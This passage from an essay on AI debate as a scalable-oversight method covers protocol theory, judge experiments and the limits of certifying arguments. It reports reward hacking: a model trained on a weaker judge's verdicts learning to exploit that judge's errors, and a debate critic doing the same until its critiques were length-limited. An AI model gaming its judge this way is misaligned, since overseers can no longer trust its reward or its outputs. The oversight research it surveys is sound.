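Without stability, the protocol becomes less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments. However, this guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's work also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to use fewer subclaims per round than the example. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the proof's original definition of stability.

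*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The second system first calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If ρ is above a set limit, the first system loses immediately. Otherwise, the second system picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The second system doesn't need to know which subclaims are true, and the guarantee holds for every question.

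Suppose a claim depends on 99 studies, each of those on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, always with two thirds in favour. If the top claim is false, at least one debate in 64 will reach a false claim at the bottom. Running 191 debates gives a 95% chance of catching the error, while checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. For the argument of 1,000 steps, any checker that is right at least 95% of the time, whether or not the argument is flawed, must ask at least 900 questions. A better debate format can't remove this limit unless it uses additional knowledge about how people judge.

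### Whether debate helps real judges

Experiments up to 2024 gave conflicting results on whether debate helps a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how one team found a benefit where an earlier team had found none. The later team attributed the difference to longer debates, a judge who could ask questions, and the fact that the judge couldn't read the story under discussion. When the judge can't read the story, a debater may help just by quoting it. More recent experiments mostly let the judge see everything.

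Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

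This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Going by the percentages, about 90 people judged the debates and 80 heard the single adviser, which is too few to be confident that the two groups' final scores really differ. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

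*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In one version the stronger model defended its solution, and in the other a second copy of the model also criticized it. The score is the average of the judge's performance on correct solutions and its performance on incorrect ones.

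| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | None |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a critic that is no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions has little to add. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

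Nobody trained the critics in these experiments to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic to win in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to exploit the weaker model's errors. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap.

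The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training. But the critic could exploit the judge too, and it won on almost every problem until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. They think this probably happens by default when developers train with debate.

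Two honest systems may help a judge more by cooperating than by opposing each other. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), using expert-level questions on which two models disagreed. A weaker judge was right 49.2% of the time when each model had to defend its answer, and 62.1% when the models could change their minds and looked for the exact point of disagreement. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a system that tried to mislead the judge.

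None of these experiments tested prover-estimator debate. Most used questions with known answers and fairly short arguments, so they provide little evidence about long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find.

### Accepting only work that can be certified

The remedy in the theory of debate is much the same as in the theory of tampered pools. The overseer accepts only work in a form that makes checking feasible, instead of trying to inspect whatever he is given. Nobody knows a practical way to search an arbitrary set of pools for every hidden cluster, but a buyer can easily check that a seller followed a published expander network. A judge can't find one flaw in an arbitrary long argument without examining most of it, but a program can check a Lean proof, and the second system in Li and colleagues' protocol can calculate whether an argument is too sensitive.

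Such a certificate covers only one kind of failure. An expander network limits what a seller can gain by arranging his lemons, but it doesn't limit how many he sells. A stable argument can tolerate scattered errors but fails if the judge makes the same mistake about most of the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

The overseer also has to reject correct work that doesn't fit the form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. But some important claims fit neither category well. For example, the claim that a large program has no security holes is false if there is a single hole, and a complete formal proof may be impractical to produce.

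An AI system may also be right for reasons it can't spell out. Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An overseer who accepts only certified work would have to reject such advice, whether it came from a human expert or an AI system.

Irving and colleagues hoped that systems trained by debate would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. The later results make this unlikely for work that depends on long, delicate arguments. The overall loss of capability depends on how much useful work stable arguments can support, which is still an open question. If the loss is large, developers who insist on certification will be at a disadvantage against those who don't, much as a rating agency that used Clayton's data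 would have lost business to a less demanding one.
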